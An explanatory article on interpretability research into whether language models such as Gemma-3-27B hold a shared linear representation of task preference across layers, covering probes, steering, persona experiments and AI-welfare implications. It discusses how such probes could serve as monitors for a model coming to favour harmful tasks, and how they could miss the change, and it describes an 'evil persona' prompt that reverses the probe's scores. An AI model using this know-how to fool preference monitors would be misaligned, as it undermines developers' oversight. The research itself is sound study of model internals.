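# Do language models represent the value of a task in the same way across many layers?

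## What would it mean for layers to share a representation of a task's value?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. When researchers offer such a model two tasks and ask it to complete one, it reliably picks some kinds of task over others. Researchers can predict these choices from the numbers the network computes while it processes a task's text, before it begins to answer. The prediction works at almost every stage of the computation. This may be because the model forms a single internal estimate of how favourable the task is and keeps that estimate in the same form from stage to stage. Other explanations are possible, and which one is correct affects how researchers can monitor such models and what they may infer about anything resembling desire in them.

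Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They studied Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, and repeated part of the work on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. In their usage, a model prefers task A to task B if it tends to choose A when offered both. This definition describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the model has feelings.

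### Layers and the residual stream

Software first splits a text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, or special markers such as the end-of-turn token that closes the user's message. The network gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers (5,376 in Gemma-3-27B), and passes it through a series of layers (62 in Gemma). In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular text, unlike its weights, which stay the same for every text after training.

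A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Here x(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and f is that layer's computation. Each layer has its own f, which also uses the vectors at earlier positions through attention, though the notation omits them. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus every update so far. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel: all the layers exchange information through it, but it does no processing itself. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it when it adds its result back.

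Since all layers work in the same 5,376-dimensional space, it makes sense to ask whether a pattern at layer 30 is the same as one at layer 50. For the same reason, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats a direction from one layer's activations as a global direction of the residual stream. The architecture allows a direction to mean the same thing at every layer but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can store different information in different subspaces (smaller sets of directions within the space). They also report hints that some components clear information from the stream by reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative.

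### Directions, probes and interventions

A direction in the stream is a fixed list of numbers, one for each entry of an activation vector. The number w·x measures how far an activation vector x lies along a direction w. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Earlier work found that many features of a text or of the model's state correspond to directions. A well-known example is the model's tendency to refuse a request.

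A linear probe finds such a direction from examples. Suppose each task has a utility, a number chosen so that differences in utility between tasks predict which one the model picks. A researcher records the activations for thousands of tasks at one layer and one token, then finds the weights w and the constant b that bring w·x + b as close as possible to the utilities. If the formula also predicts the utilities of tasks outside the training set, the activations at that layer contain information about preference that a weighted sum can extract. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector. A successful probe does not show that the model itself extracts this information, because the researcher computes the weighted sum and the network may not compute it at any layer.

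Researchers address this gap by intervening on the activations. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and observe whether its behaviour changes. In ablation, they remove the activations' component along the direction, which for a direction w of length one means replacing each activation vector x with x − (w·x)w. Steering can show that the direction can influence a choice, while ablation can show that the choice depends on it. A model with several ways of computing the same decision could respond strongly to steering but hardly at all to ablation.

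Activation patching uses activations from a real run instead of an artificial vector. For instance, Gilg and colleagues gave the model a pair of tasks in one order, recorded the activations at the end-of-turn token, and pasted them into a run with the same tasks in the opposite order. If the model then switches its choice, the pasted activations must have carried information about which option to take. Patching replaces everything at the chosen layer and token, so it shows where this information is but not which direction carries it.

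### Evaluative and descriptive representations

A probe can predict a model's preferences perfectly without detecting a representation of value. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, because it encodes how favourable the ice cream is to the system in its current context. Representing it as cold is descriptive, because the ice cream is cold whether or not anyone wants it. If a model liked cold things, a probe for coldness would predict its preferences fairly well.

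Any probe for task preferences is open to the same confusion. In an earlier research report by Gilg, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gemma strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests, so a probe could score well by detecting that a text is a mathematics problem. The descriptive feature could also be less crude. The report gives the analogy of a system that tracks whether an action leads to food. Such a system would closely follow the value of actions but would still be describing their consequences.

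Gilg and colleagues call a representation evaluative only if it has three properties. It must predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts. Its response to a task must change when the model's evaluation of that task changes. Steering along it must change what the model chooses.

The second requirement is the main one that separates an evaluative representation from a descriptive one. If researchers put the sentence "You hate cheese" before a task about cheese, the topic stays the same, so a topic detector should give the same reading as before. An evaluative representation should give a lower reading as the model becomes less likely to choose the task. This test is useful but not conclusive, because the added sentence changes the context as well as the preference. A descriptive feature that detects a match between the task and something the prompt says the model hates could shift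 in the same way. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin discusses a philosophical counterpart to the requirement that a value representation affect choice. He asks what makes a state an evaluation of something. On the input side, the state might have to track how good or bad the thing is, but he notes that this involves tracking some descriptive property, so it may not settle whether the state is evaluative. On the output side, the state has to motivate an action that implies a stance towards the thing, such as approaching it, avoiding it or continuing with it. Merely influencing action is not enough. For example, if past conditioning makes someone turn left at a junction, the state that triggers the turn affects behaviour without evaluating the junction.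 Steering results are therefore stronger evidence that a direction represents value when the same direction also tracks changes in preference.

### Three accounts of what the probes find

Suppose researchers train a separate probe at each of many layers, and every probe predicts the model's choices. At least three explanations fit this result.

If layers share a representation of a task's value, one direction (or one small subspace) encodes that value across a broad band of layers. A probe trained on layer 30 would then measure the same quantity at layer 50. Gilg and colleagues favour this view for most of Gemma's depth.

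If the encoding is layer-specific, each layer represents the task's value along a different direction. A layer might read the value from one direction, write it to another and erase the original. A probe trained at any layer would find the value there, but it would fail when applied to a different layer.

On the descriptive-features account, the probes predict the model's utilities from descriptive features, not from a representation of value. At each layer, the residual stream holds information about properties such as topic, difficulty, length and harmfulness. Since the model's choices depend on these properties, some weighted sum of them predicts its utilities, and training a probe finds that sum. One result in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* is consistent with this account. Gilg also trained probes on activations from Gemma before it was trained as an assistant,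 when it only continued text and hardly had preferences of the assistant's kind. Those probes still predicted the finished assistant's utilities, with a correlation of 0.63. Gilg suggests that the early model may already represent what the character it is currently imitating values, or that it may hold complex descriptive features that later training turns into evaluative ones.

Shared representation and layer-specific encoding differ on format, meaning whether the direction stays the same across layers. The descriptive account is about content and is compatible with either format. If the stream carries topic and harmfulness along stable directions, probes that rely on them will point in similar directions at many layers, even though none of them reads value. Agreement between layers is therefore not evidence against the descriptive account. Mixed cases are also possible, and perhaps likely,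 because a model presumably has to work out what a task is before it can value it. Early probes might then depend on descriptions and later ones on an evaluation.

A shared representation can arise in two ways, which the formula for the residual stream helps to distinguish. For a direction w, the reading w·x(m) at layer m equals the reading w·x(l) at an earlier layer l plus whatever the layers in between have added along w. In passive persistence, some layer writes the value once and later layers add little of relevance along w, so the reading stays about the same. In active maintenance, later layers refresh the value, correct it as more information arrives, or read it to compute something else.

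Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, information can persist without later layers doing anything to maintain it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that addition ensures that information survives and is gradually refined with depth. Elhage and colleagues make the more cautious and more accurate claim that information persists unless another layer actively deletes it. Some evidence suggests that persistence is largely passive near the end of the network. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) cites earlier observations that the last layers often barely update the stream. A probe on those layers might read the model's preference very accurately even though no remaining layer uses it.

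### Why the question matters

Whether layers share a representation matters in practice when choosing which layer to use. Suppose a developer wants a warning when a model comes to favour harmful tasks. If the representation is shared, one probe could work across a whole band of layers, and the choice among them would be mostly a matter of convenience. Agreement among ten layers would not then count as ten independent confirmations, since the probe would be reading the same signal at each. If the encodings are layer-specific, each layer needs its own probe, and a vector from one layer may not have the intended effect when added at another. If the probes rely on descriptive features, the monitor will tend to miss the change the developer built it to detect, because the tasks look the same as before even though the model's preferences among them have changed.

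Persistence and maintenance matter more for steering than for reading. An intervention can change behaviour only if it comes before the computation that uses the value. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues read preferences best from layer 32, but steering had its largest effect earlier, at layer 23, so the best layer for reading need not be the best layer for steering.

The question also bears on arguments about AI welfare. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) sets out two routes to moral patienthood, the status of mattering morally for one's own sake. One is consciousness. The other is robust agency, the ability to pursue goals through certain cognitive states. The simplest form of robust agency requires states that represent what is, what ought to be and what to do, and that work together to turn inputs into behaviour. Such an agent might have desires, and on one theory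 of welfare its life goes better when they are satisfied and worse when they are frustrated, even if it never experiences the difference. Some philosophers think this holds only for conscious beings, but others disagree. Ladak, for example, cited in *Artificial Persons* (2026), concludes that systems with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have moral standing whether or not they are conscious.

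Many philosophical views identify desires with evaluative representations that drive behaviour. If the descriptive account is correct, the direction is not a desire on these views, because it represents only correlates of value. Whether the direction stays the same from layer to layer seems less important, since a state could play the role of a desire while its encoding changed between layers. Depth may still matter if, as Butlin tentatively suggests, experiences that feel good or bad serve as inputs to further cognition rather than causing actions directly. In AlphaGo, a value network scores possible future positions, and the scores then influence which moves the program makes. A deep Q-network instead outputs the values of actions themselves, which seem to him more like feelings of motivation because they come at the end of the evaluation. In a language model, a value that later layers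 use would resemble AlphaGo's scores more than a value that stays in the residual stream unused.

Gilg and colleagues did not test for consciousness or welfare, and they do not take their results to show that language models can have experiences that feel good or bad. Some theories treat evaluative representations as necessary but not sufficient for such experiences. Gilg and colleagues add that a welfare subject seems to need broadly consistent preferences, whereas a model's preferences change with the persona, or character, it adopts. If anything here is a candidate for welfare, they think it is more likely to be a persona than the model as a whole.

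## How is a model's valuation of a task measured and read from its activations?

Before researchers can train a probe to predict utilities, they have to estimate those utilities from the model's choices.

### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed the method that Gilg and colleagues use. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Gilg and colleagues instead offer the model two tasks and have it choose one and complete it, so the model acts on its preference as well as reporting it.

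The order of the options can affect the model's answer. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They ask each question ten times in each order and average the results, so always answering "A" counts as an even split between the options. Across a wide range of models, this averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices.

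When measuring utilities, Gilg and colleagues instead show each pair of tasks in one order, chosen at random. If the model tends to pick the first task, that tendency adds noise but, over many comparisons, shouldn't systematically favour any task.

To turn choices into utilities, both groups use a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the value of an option varies from one occasion to the next. The value of task A on a given occasion is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μA and variance σA². The model picks whichever task has the higher draw. If the draws are independent, then:

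P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability: Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* uses a simpler version, which amounts to assuming the same amount of noise for every task and choosing units that make the denominator equal to one:

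P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

Suppose a short story has a utility of 1.5, a spreadsheet formula 0.5 and a phishing email −0.5. The model should choose the story over the formula 84% of the time, and the formula over the email just as often, because both gaps are 1. The gap between the story and the email is 2, so it should choose the story 98% of the time.

Researchers infer the utilities from the model's choices. From the two 84% results, they would estimate gaps of about 1 and could predict the 98% result before testing it. If the model instead chose the email over the story half the time, no three utilities could reproduce all the results. Because the method can fail in this way, a good fit is evidence that a single scale describes the model's choices.

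When there are thousands of tasks, software searches for the utilities that make all the observed choices most probable. Only the differences between utilities matter, because adding the same number to every utility would not change any prediction.

A pool of 6,000 tasks contains almost 18 million pairs, far too many to test. The procedure that Mazeika and colleagues use begins with random pairs and fits provisional utilities. It then repeatedly selects pairs whose utilities look close and whose members have had few comparisons so far, since these tend to be the most informative. For their 500 outcomes they needed 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg used the same procedure with about 15 comparisons per task. He repeated the measurement three times with different random seeds, and the new utilities had a correlation of 0.94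 with the originals. (The correlation here and below is Pearson's r, which is 1 when two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.)

The fitted utilities predict most choices, but not all. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out comparisons, while utilities fitted to random answers predicted 50.3%. Gilg reports around 87% for Gemma. Even a probe that recovered the utilities exactly would therefore mispredict some choices.

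Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They gave a model one outcome at a time and trained linear probes on its activations to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. In the smaller models, even the probes on the best layer had accuracy near chance. In larger models, the probes were almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices, and their error was lower at deeper layers. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that large models contain representations of utility. However, larger models also represent the content of a sentence in more detail, so a probe that relied on descriptive features would probably improve with scale too.

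### From activations to a predicted utility

Gilg and colleagues drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections. WildChat contains real requests to ChatGPT, Alpaca contains short instructions, and MATH contains competition problems. BailBench contains harmful requests that tend to provoke refusals, and STRESS-TEST contains prompts that bring values into conflict. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to tune one of its settings and 1,000 to test it. They measured the utilities for training and testing in separate runs, so that shared errors couldn't inflate the probe's test score.

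The model provides activations as it reads a prompt that contains only one task and mentions no choice. The probe therefore has to rely on something the model computes about the task itself rather than on a decision between two options.

On Gemma, the residual stream is read at the end-of-turn token, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its response. The next two tokens work almost equally well, with correlations that differ by less than 0.01, but an average over the task's tokens predicts noticeably worse. On Qwen, the residual stream is read at the last token before the response begins, which worked slightly better.

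The probe has 5,376 weights for Gemma but only 4,000 tasks to learn from. With more weights than examples, ordinary regression could match every training utility by exploiting accidents of the sample, and it would then predict new tasks badly. Ridge regression avoids this by penalising large weights. It chooses w and b to minimise:

Σ (μi − w·xi − b)² + α‖w‖²

The first term adds up the squared prediction errors over all training tasks, where xi is the activation vector for task i. The second term is the penalty, which grows with the squared length of w. A larger α forces the probe to rely on patterns that hold across many tasks. Gilg and colleagues used the 1,000 tuning tasks to choose α, but the exact value makes little difference. At layer 32 of Gemma, the correlation on those tasks was 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862 when α was 1,000, 4,642 and 21,544, respectively.

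The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the probe's direction. Gilg and colleagues repeated the whole fit five times at layer 32, leaving out one collection of tasks each time. The remaining tasks' new utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.931 to 0.990. They compared the preference vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It ranged from 0.959 without BailBench down to 0.705 without Alpaca. Two probes at the same layer can therefore differ this much merely because their training tasks differ. So a cosine well below 1 between probes from different layers need not mean that the model encodes value differently at those layers.

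### How well the probes predict

On held-out tasks, the probe's predictions correlate with the measured utilities at about 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. For Gemma, this means the predictions account for about three quarters of the variation in utility. The paper's methods section describes a test pool of 1,000 tasks, but the appendix on accuracy describes a held-out pool of 4,000.

These figures come from tasks that resemble the training tasks, so a probe could do well by recognising which topics the model favours. To test this, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every topic. They found correlations of 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen. Rules about particular topics therefore can't explain these correlations, though features that cut across topics, such as difficulty, length or tone, still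 could. Qwen's correlation fell about twice as far as Gemma's, which suggests that the Qwen probe gained more from topic-specific information.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports similar results from an earlier version of the experiment, with 10,000 training tasks and a probe at layer 31 of Gemma. The correlation was 0.86 on familiar topics and 0.82 on unseen ones. The probe correctly predicted Gemma's choice between two tasks 77% of the time, while the utilities set a ceiling of about 87%.

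Gilg also applied the procedure to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and obtained a correlation of 0.915 at layer 18. The probe did poorly on safety-related topics, and oddly it did better on them when they were absent from its training data. Gilg attributes this to GPT-OSS refusing about 35% of the harmful requests. A refusal is hard to interpret as a choice between two tasks, so the utilities for these topics were probably too noisy to help with training.

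### Comparisons with text encoders and a base model

Researchers can estimate how much a description of the task can explain by training the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that converts a passage into a vector summarising its content. The encoder does not choose between tasks, so its vectors should mostly reflect what the tasks are.

In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe on a small encoder with 22 million parameters reached a correlation of only 0.35 on unseen topics. A commenter objected that the encoder was too weak for a fair comparison. Gilg then tried the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which predicted Gemma's preferences almost as well as the pre-trained version of Gemma did. The small encoder's score had therefore greatly understated how well a good description of a task can predict those preferences.

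Gilg and colleagues use the larger encoder as their baseline. The probes on Gemma and Qwen outperform it, especially on unseen topics, so the activations contain information about preference that the encoder's vectors lack or that a linear probe can't read from them. This extra information could be evaluative, or it could be a richer description of the task. Gemma has to work out how to carry out a task, so it may represent details, such as difficulty, that the encoder's vectors leave out. The encoder is also not a purely descriptive baseline, because text is full of evaluations. Gilg and colleagues accept that a probe trained to predict utilities may pick up some of these from the encoder's vectors.

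Similarly, much of the pre-trained Gemma model's accuracy may come from information about a task's content rather than its value, since the larger encoder comes close to the model's correlation of 0.63 with the finished assistant's utilities. The finished model's advantage over the pre-trained one is largest on harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding. Gilg notes that later training concentrates on these areas, so we would expect this pattern if that training gave the model its valuations.

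A weakness of this comparison is that Gilg read the finished model at a special token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, but the pre-trained model at the last ordinary token of the prompt. He acknowledged in the discussion below the report that later training might only teach the model to collect information about a request at the boundary between turns. A probe there would then become more accurate even if the model represented the same descriptive features as before.

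### Changing the preference while keeping the task

To test whether the probe's score changes with the model's preferences, Gilg wrote six tasks about each of eight subjects, including cheese, cats, gardening and rainy weather. None of the eight was among the training topics. He then added a prompt such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". For each task, he measured how much the prompt changed the probe's score and the model's probability of choosing the task.

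On tasks about the subject of the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. Gilg and colleagues report in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* that this result holds for both Gemma and Qwen. When they included tasks on other subjects, the correlation was 0.65. The 0.95 figure may exaggerate the probe's precision, because the prompts push preferences strongly up or down, and a probe that got the direction right and the size roughly right would already score well.

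He also measured complete sets of utilities again under the new prompts. These correlated at only 0.11 with the model's usual utilities, so the prompts had changed its preferences substantially. The original probe, applied to activations recorded under the new prompts, predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63, which it could not have done if its score for each task had stayed the same.

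The probe might still be responding to a simple match between the prompt and the task. To help rule this out, Gilg embedded each subject in an unrelated kind of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. One prompt said that the model loved cheese and found mathematics tedious, and another said the reverse. Both prompts mention cheese and mathematics, so a feature that detected only mentions would give the same reading for each. Across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in behaviour at 0.88, compared with 0.86 for prompts that mentioned only the subject.

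Gilg and colleagues point out that these prompts do not specify how to weigh a love of cheese against a dislike of mathematics, so the model has to settle the conflict itself. The probe's output follows the outcome, which is evidence against the idea that the probe measures obedience to an instruction. A descriptive account could still fit the result, but it would need separate features for a liked subject and a disliked kind of task, weighted roughly as they are in the model's choices, and that combination would function much like an evaluation.

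The most precise of these tests changes one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character the model plays. In one version the character is fascinated by TED talks on AI, and in the other the character finds them painfully dull. The other nine sentences and the tasks stay the same. Gilg and colleagues compared the two versions across 50 tasks and ranked the tasks by how strongly the probe responded. On Gemma, the task that matched the edited sentence ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons and second in the other four, behind a similar task. On Qwen, it ranked first in 26 of 28, and both failures involved the same mathematics problem.

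Random guessing would put the right task first about once in 50 attempts, so the result is far beyond chance. Gilg and colleagues argue that the edit should not affect a descriptive probe. This is true of a probe that reads only the task, but it is less clear for one with access to the whole prompt, since the activations could encode that the task is about something the character enjoys. The model could represent that fact about the character without itself favouring the task.

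### The evil persona

One test uses a persona whose preferences conflict with the assistant's. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests from BailBench and had a language model rewrite each one as a harmless request on the same topic. They supplied a response that fulfilled each request, as though Gemma had written it, and applied the probe at the end of that response. They did this once with Gemma in its usual role and once after a prompt telling it that it was Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting.

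When Gemma was in its usual role, the probe scored harmful conversations an average of 4.52 lower than harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 higher. Another persona, Aura, claims to have subjective experience but is not cruel. It narrowed the original gap without reversing it, which suggests that adding a persona is not enough to cause a reversal.

The text encoder gave a different result. Its probe scored harmful conversations 3.23 lower than harmless ones in the usual role and 1.01 lower under the evil persona, so the persona shifted the scores in the expected direction but did not reverse the gap. Gilg and colleagues take the contrast with Gemma as a sign that Gemma represents what the current persona favours, beyond what an encoder can detect from the text of the conversation.

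The reversal is much less general than the prediction results, and appears clearly only on Gemma at the end of the assistant's response. When Gilg and colleagues applied the probe at the end of the user's message, the gap narrowed on both models but did not reverse. The same happened on Qwen at the end of the response. The Gemma probe was fitted to activations from the end of the user's message, so the reversal that best distinguishes it from the encoder does not appear at the position where it was fitted.

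Results on true and false statements also complicate the comparison. The Gemma probe scores true statements about 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones, but the gap reverses to −1.84 if the prompt describes a compulsive liar. The encoder separates true statements from false ones about as well, and its gap also reverses when the prompt tells the model always to lie. At the end of the user's message, the encoder separates harmful requests from harmless ones better than the preference vector does.

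Gilg and colleagues use the encoder's reversal on truth to show that it is a demanding baseline. Since the encoder can respond to a persona, its failure to reverse under the evil persona is informative. But the encoder never chooses a task, so its reversal on truth also shows that a reversal can come from representing the text alone, which weakens reversals as evidence of value. The argument for an evaluative representation therefore depends on the cases where the model and the encoder differ, and the clearest of these is limited to one persona on one model at one position. The cheese and biography results broaden the evidence, because they link the probe to finer changes in preference and hold on both models. The steering experiments add a different kind of evidence.

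These tests also cover only part of the network's depth. Gilg and colleagues selected a layer for each model by how well its probe predicted utilities, and the evil-persona result comes from layer 32 of Gemma. Gilg's earlier preference-shift experiments used layer 31. Probes at many other layers also predict utilities well, but descriptive features could produce that accuracy. The evidence that a probe follows changes in preference comes mostly from the middle of the network, apart from a check at five layers of how well probes transfer between personas. Whether that evidence extends to layer 5 or layer 55 depends partly on whether the probes there found the same direction as those in the middle.

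## Do probes trained at different layers find the same direction?

Gilg and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of 20 layers of Gemma, about every third layer between 2 and 59, to see whether the signal they had found at layer 32 exists at other depths. They measured each probe's accuracy, compared the probes' directions, and tested each probe on activations from the other layers.

### Accuracy at each layer

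At layer 2, the probe's predictions already have a correlation of about 0.6 with the utilities of held-out tasks. The correlation peaks at 0.825 to 0.835 around layers 29 to 32, then declines slowly through layer 59. Gilg and colleagues give a higher correlation of 0.867 for layer 32 in their main results, so the two evaluations must differ in some way. So the shape of the curve matters more here than its height.

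The result at layer 2 suggests that we shouldn't infer much from a probe's accuracy. By then the model has had only two or three attention steps to move information about the request to the end-of-turn token, so it is unlikely to have evaluated the task. The token more likely holds information about the words in the request. A word such as "integral" or "bribe" is a good indicator of the kind of task, and therefore of whether Gemma will choose it. The layer 2 probe's correlation of 0.6 accounts for 36% of the variation in utility, and the best probe in the sweep accounts for about 69%. So around half of what the best probe explains is already available at layer 2.

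Accuracy also can't show whether two layers use the same format. Probes at layers 32 and 50 could be equally accurate with the same weights or with completely different ones.

### Comparing directions and swapping layers

Gilg and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the preference vectors of every pair of layers. The vectors fall into two groups. Those from layers 2 to 17 are loosely aligned. Those from layers 29 to 59 are more closely aligned, with a cosine of at least 0.5 between any two and at least 0.8 between neighbouring layers in the sample. Vectors from the early group are nearly at right angles to vectors from the late group. The same pattern appears at the end-of-turn token and at the next token, the role marker that names the assistant as the speaker.

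The other comparison measures cross-layer transfer by applying each layer's probe, without retraining, to the activations from every layer and correlating its predictions with the utilities of held-out tasks. The 20 layers give a grid of 400 correlations, with each probe's accuracy at its own layer on the diagonal. Probes from the late block, layers 26 to 59, are roughly interchangeable. Each predicts well at any other layer in the block, with correlations close to those on the diagonal. Probes transfer poorly between early and late layers in both directions.

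Gilg and colleagues interpret the two grids as evidence of "a single axis held stable across most of the network". Counting from layer 26, where good transfer begins, the late block covers 34 of Gemma's 62 layers, or 55%. It covers 31 layers, or half, if it starts at layer 29, where the more closely aligned group of vectors begins. "Most" is barely true, and "the second half of the network" would be a better description.

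According to the paper, its main experiments act on this shared axis and not on a direction specific to one layer. That is reasonable for the evil-persona experiment, which used the probe from layer 32. It is less secure for the main steering experiment, which used a probe trained at layer 23 and added its direction at the same layer. Layer 23 lies between the two groups of vectors and before the block in which probes transfer well. Its vector may be an early form of the late axis or something partly different, depending on its cosines with later vectors, which the description of the two groups does not specify.

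Probes trained at late layers work in the second half of the network but perform poorly in roughly the first quarter. If the same weights hardly predict utility at layer 5 but predict it well at layer 32, the layers in between must have changed something along that direction. They may have added information about preference there, or removed something unrelated that was obscuring it.

### How similar are vectors with a cosine of 0.5?

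In 5,376 dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is far more than chance would produce, even though the corresponding angle of 60 degrees looks like weak agreement in two dimensions. The cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√5,376, or 0.014, so 0.5 is more than 35 standard deviations above that average.

That comparison is a weak test, because all 20 probes were trained on the same tasks to predict the same utilities and so should be related. A stricter test is to compare the differences between layers with how much the vector changes at a single layer when only the training tasks change. The refits that left out one collection of tasks at a time measure that change.

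| Pair of vectors in Gemma | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two random directions | about 0, with a spread of 0.014 |
| An early layer (2–17) and a late layer (29–59) | close to 0 |
| Two personas, both at layer 32 | 0.09 on average, 0.31 at most |
| Any two late layers (29–59) | at least 0.5 |
| Two neighbouring late layers in the sample | at least 0.8 |
| Layer 32, original and refit without Alpaca | 0.705 |
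| Layer 32, original and refit without MATH | 0.748 |
| Layer 32, original and refit without STRESS-TEST | 0.801 |
| Layer 32, original and refit without WildChat | 0.830 |
| Layer 32, original and refit without BailBench | 0.959 |

Moving about three layers within the late block therefore changes the vector no more than removing some of the collections does. Removing a collection is a fairly large change, because Alpaca, MATH and WildChat each supply about a quarter of the probe's 4,000 training tasks, and the utilities also change slightly because Gilg and colleagues refitted them. Layers far apart in the block may differ by more than any of these refits, since the lower bound on their similarity is 0.5 and the lowest similarity for a refit is 0.705. Any such difference can't come from the training tasks, because the probes at all layers used the same ones.

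More than one kind of structure could also produce a minimum cosine of 0.5. For example, each late vector might combine a core that is the same at every layer with an equally large part unique to its own layer. Every pair would then have a cosine of 0.5, however far apart the layers were. Neighbouring layers could reach 0.8 only if they also shared some of what lies outside the core.

Alternatively, there might be no fixed core, and the vector could turn slightly from each sampled layer to the next, each time towards a dimension it had not used before. The cosine between the first and last vectors would then be the product of the cosines at each step. There are ten steps from layer 29 to layer 59, so a cosine of 0.93 at each step would give 0.93¹⁰, or about 0.48. A steady turn could thus come close to the reported minimum, and a slightly slower one would match it. The phrase "a single axis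 held stable" describes a fixed core much better than a steady turn. In the grid of cosines, the values should level off as the distance between layers grows if there is a fixed core, but keep falling if the vector turns steadily.

### Weights and activation patterns

The cosines compare the probes' weights, but a probe's weights don't necessarily point in the direction the activations move when a task's value changes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain the difference for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. If one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the patient's heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat, the best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. The second sensor gets as large a weight as the first even though it doesn't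 pick up the brain signal.

A classifier can even give an uninformative sensor more weight than an informative one. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition, and the second sensor is unrelated to it. The best linear classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first, because this cancels noise they share, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. They warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

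They call the weights an extraction filter, because they are a recipe for getting the signal out of the data. The activation pattern describes how strongly, and with which sign, the signal shows up in each measurement. For a single signal, the pattern a follows from the weights w by

a ∝ Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements: the variance of each one and the covariance of each pair. In a language model, the measurements are the entries of the activation vector, and the formula amounts to taking the covariance of each entry with the probe's output. Weights and pattern can be proportional only if the measurements are uncorrelated with one another, which, according to Haufe and colleagues, hardly ever holds in real brain data.

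Two small cases show how this affects the comparison between layers. Let v be a task's value and let n be something unrelated, such as its length. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and they are independent. Each layer's activations consist of just two numbers. In the first case, these are:

layer A = (v + 3n, n)

layer B = (v, n)

If the value rises by one and the length stays the same, the activations at both layers move by (1, 0), so the two layers represent value along the same direction. But a probe at layer A has to cancel the 3n in the first entry, so its weights are (1, −3). At layer B, the first entry is already v, so the weights are (1, 0). The cosine between the two probes is 1/√10, or 0.32. The formula recovers the common direction at layer A, where the entries have variances of 10 and 1 and a covariance of 3, so Σw = (10 − 9, 3 − 3) = (1, 0).

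Transfer also fails in this case. The probe from layer A computes v − 3n when applied to layer B, which has a correlation of only 0.32 with value. The probe from layer B computes v + 3n when applied to layer A, which has the same correlation. A low cosine and poor transfer could therefore mean only that the two layers represent unrelated information differently. We would expect the split between early and late layers in Gemma if the model first describes a task and evaluates it later. For this reason, though, the split does not by itself show that the early layers represent value along a different direction, if they represent it at all.

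The second case produces the opposite error:

layer A = (v, n)

layer B = (v, 2v + n)

At both layers the first entry equals v, so both probes have weights (1, 0). Their cosine is 1 and transfer is perfect. Yet a change in value moves layer A along (1, 0) and layer B along (1, 2), and these directions have a cosine of only 1/√5, or 0.45. Layer B holds extra information about value in its second entry, and the probe ignores it because the first entry is enough. (The penalty in ridge regression would shift a little weight to the second entry, but unless the penalty were large, the probes would remain almost parallel.)

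High cosines and good transfer are evidence of a shared readout, meaning that one set of weights recovers the information at many layers. This is enough for a developer who wants one monitor that works throughout the late block. It also counts against a strictly layer-specific encoding there, since a later component with fixed weights could read the value at any layer in the block. But it doesn't show whether a change in value alters the activations in the same way at each layer. Researchers would have to compare activation patterns to find out, and the cosines that Gilg and colleagues report are between weights.

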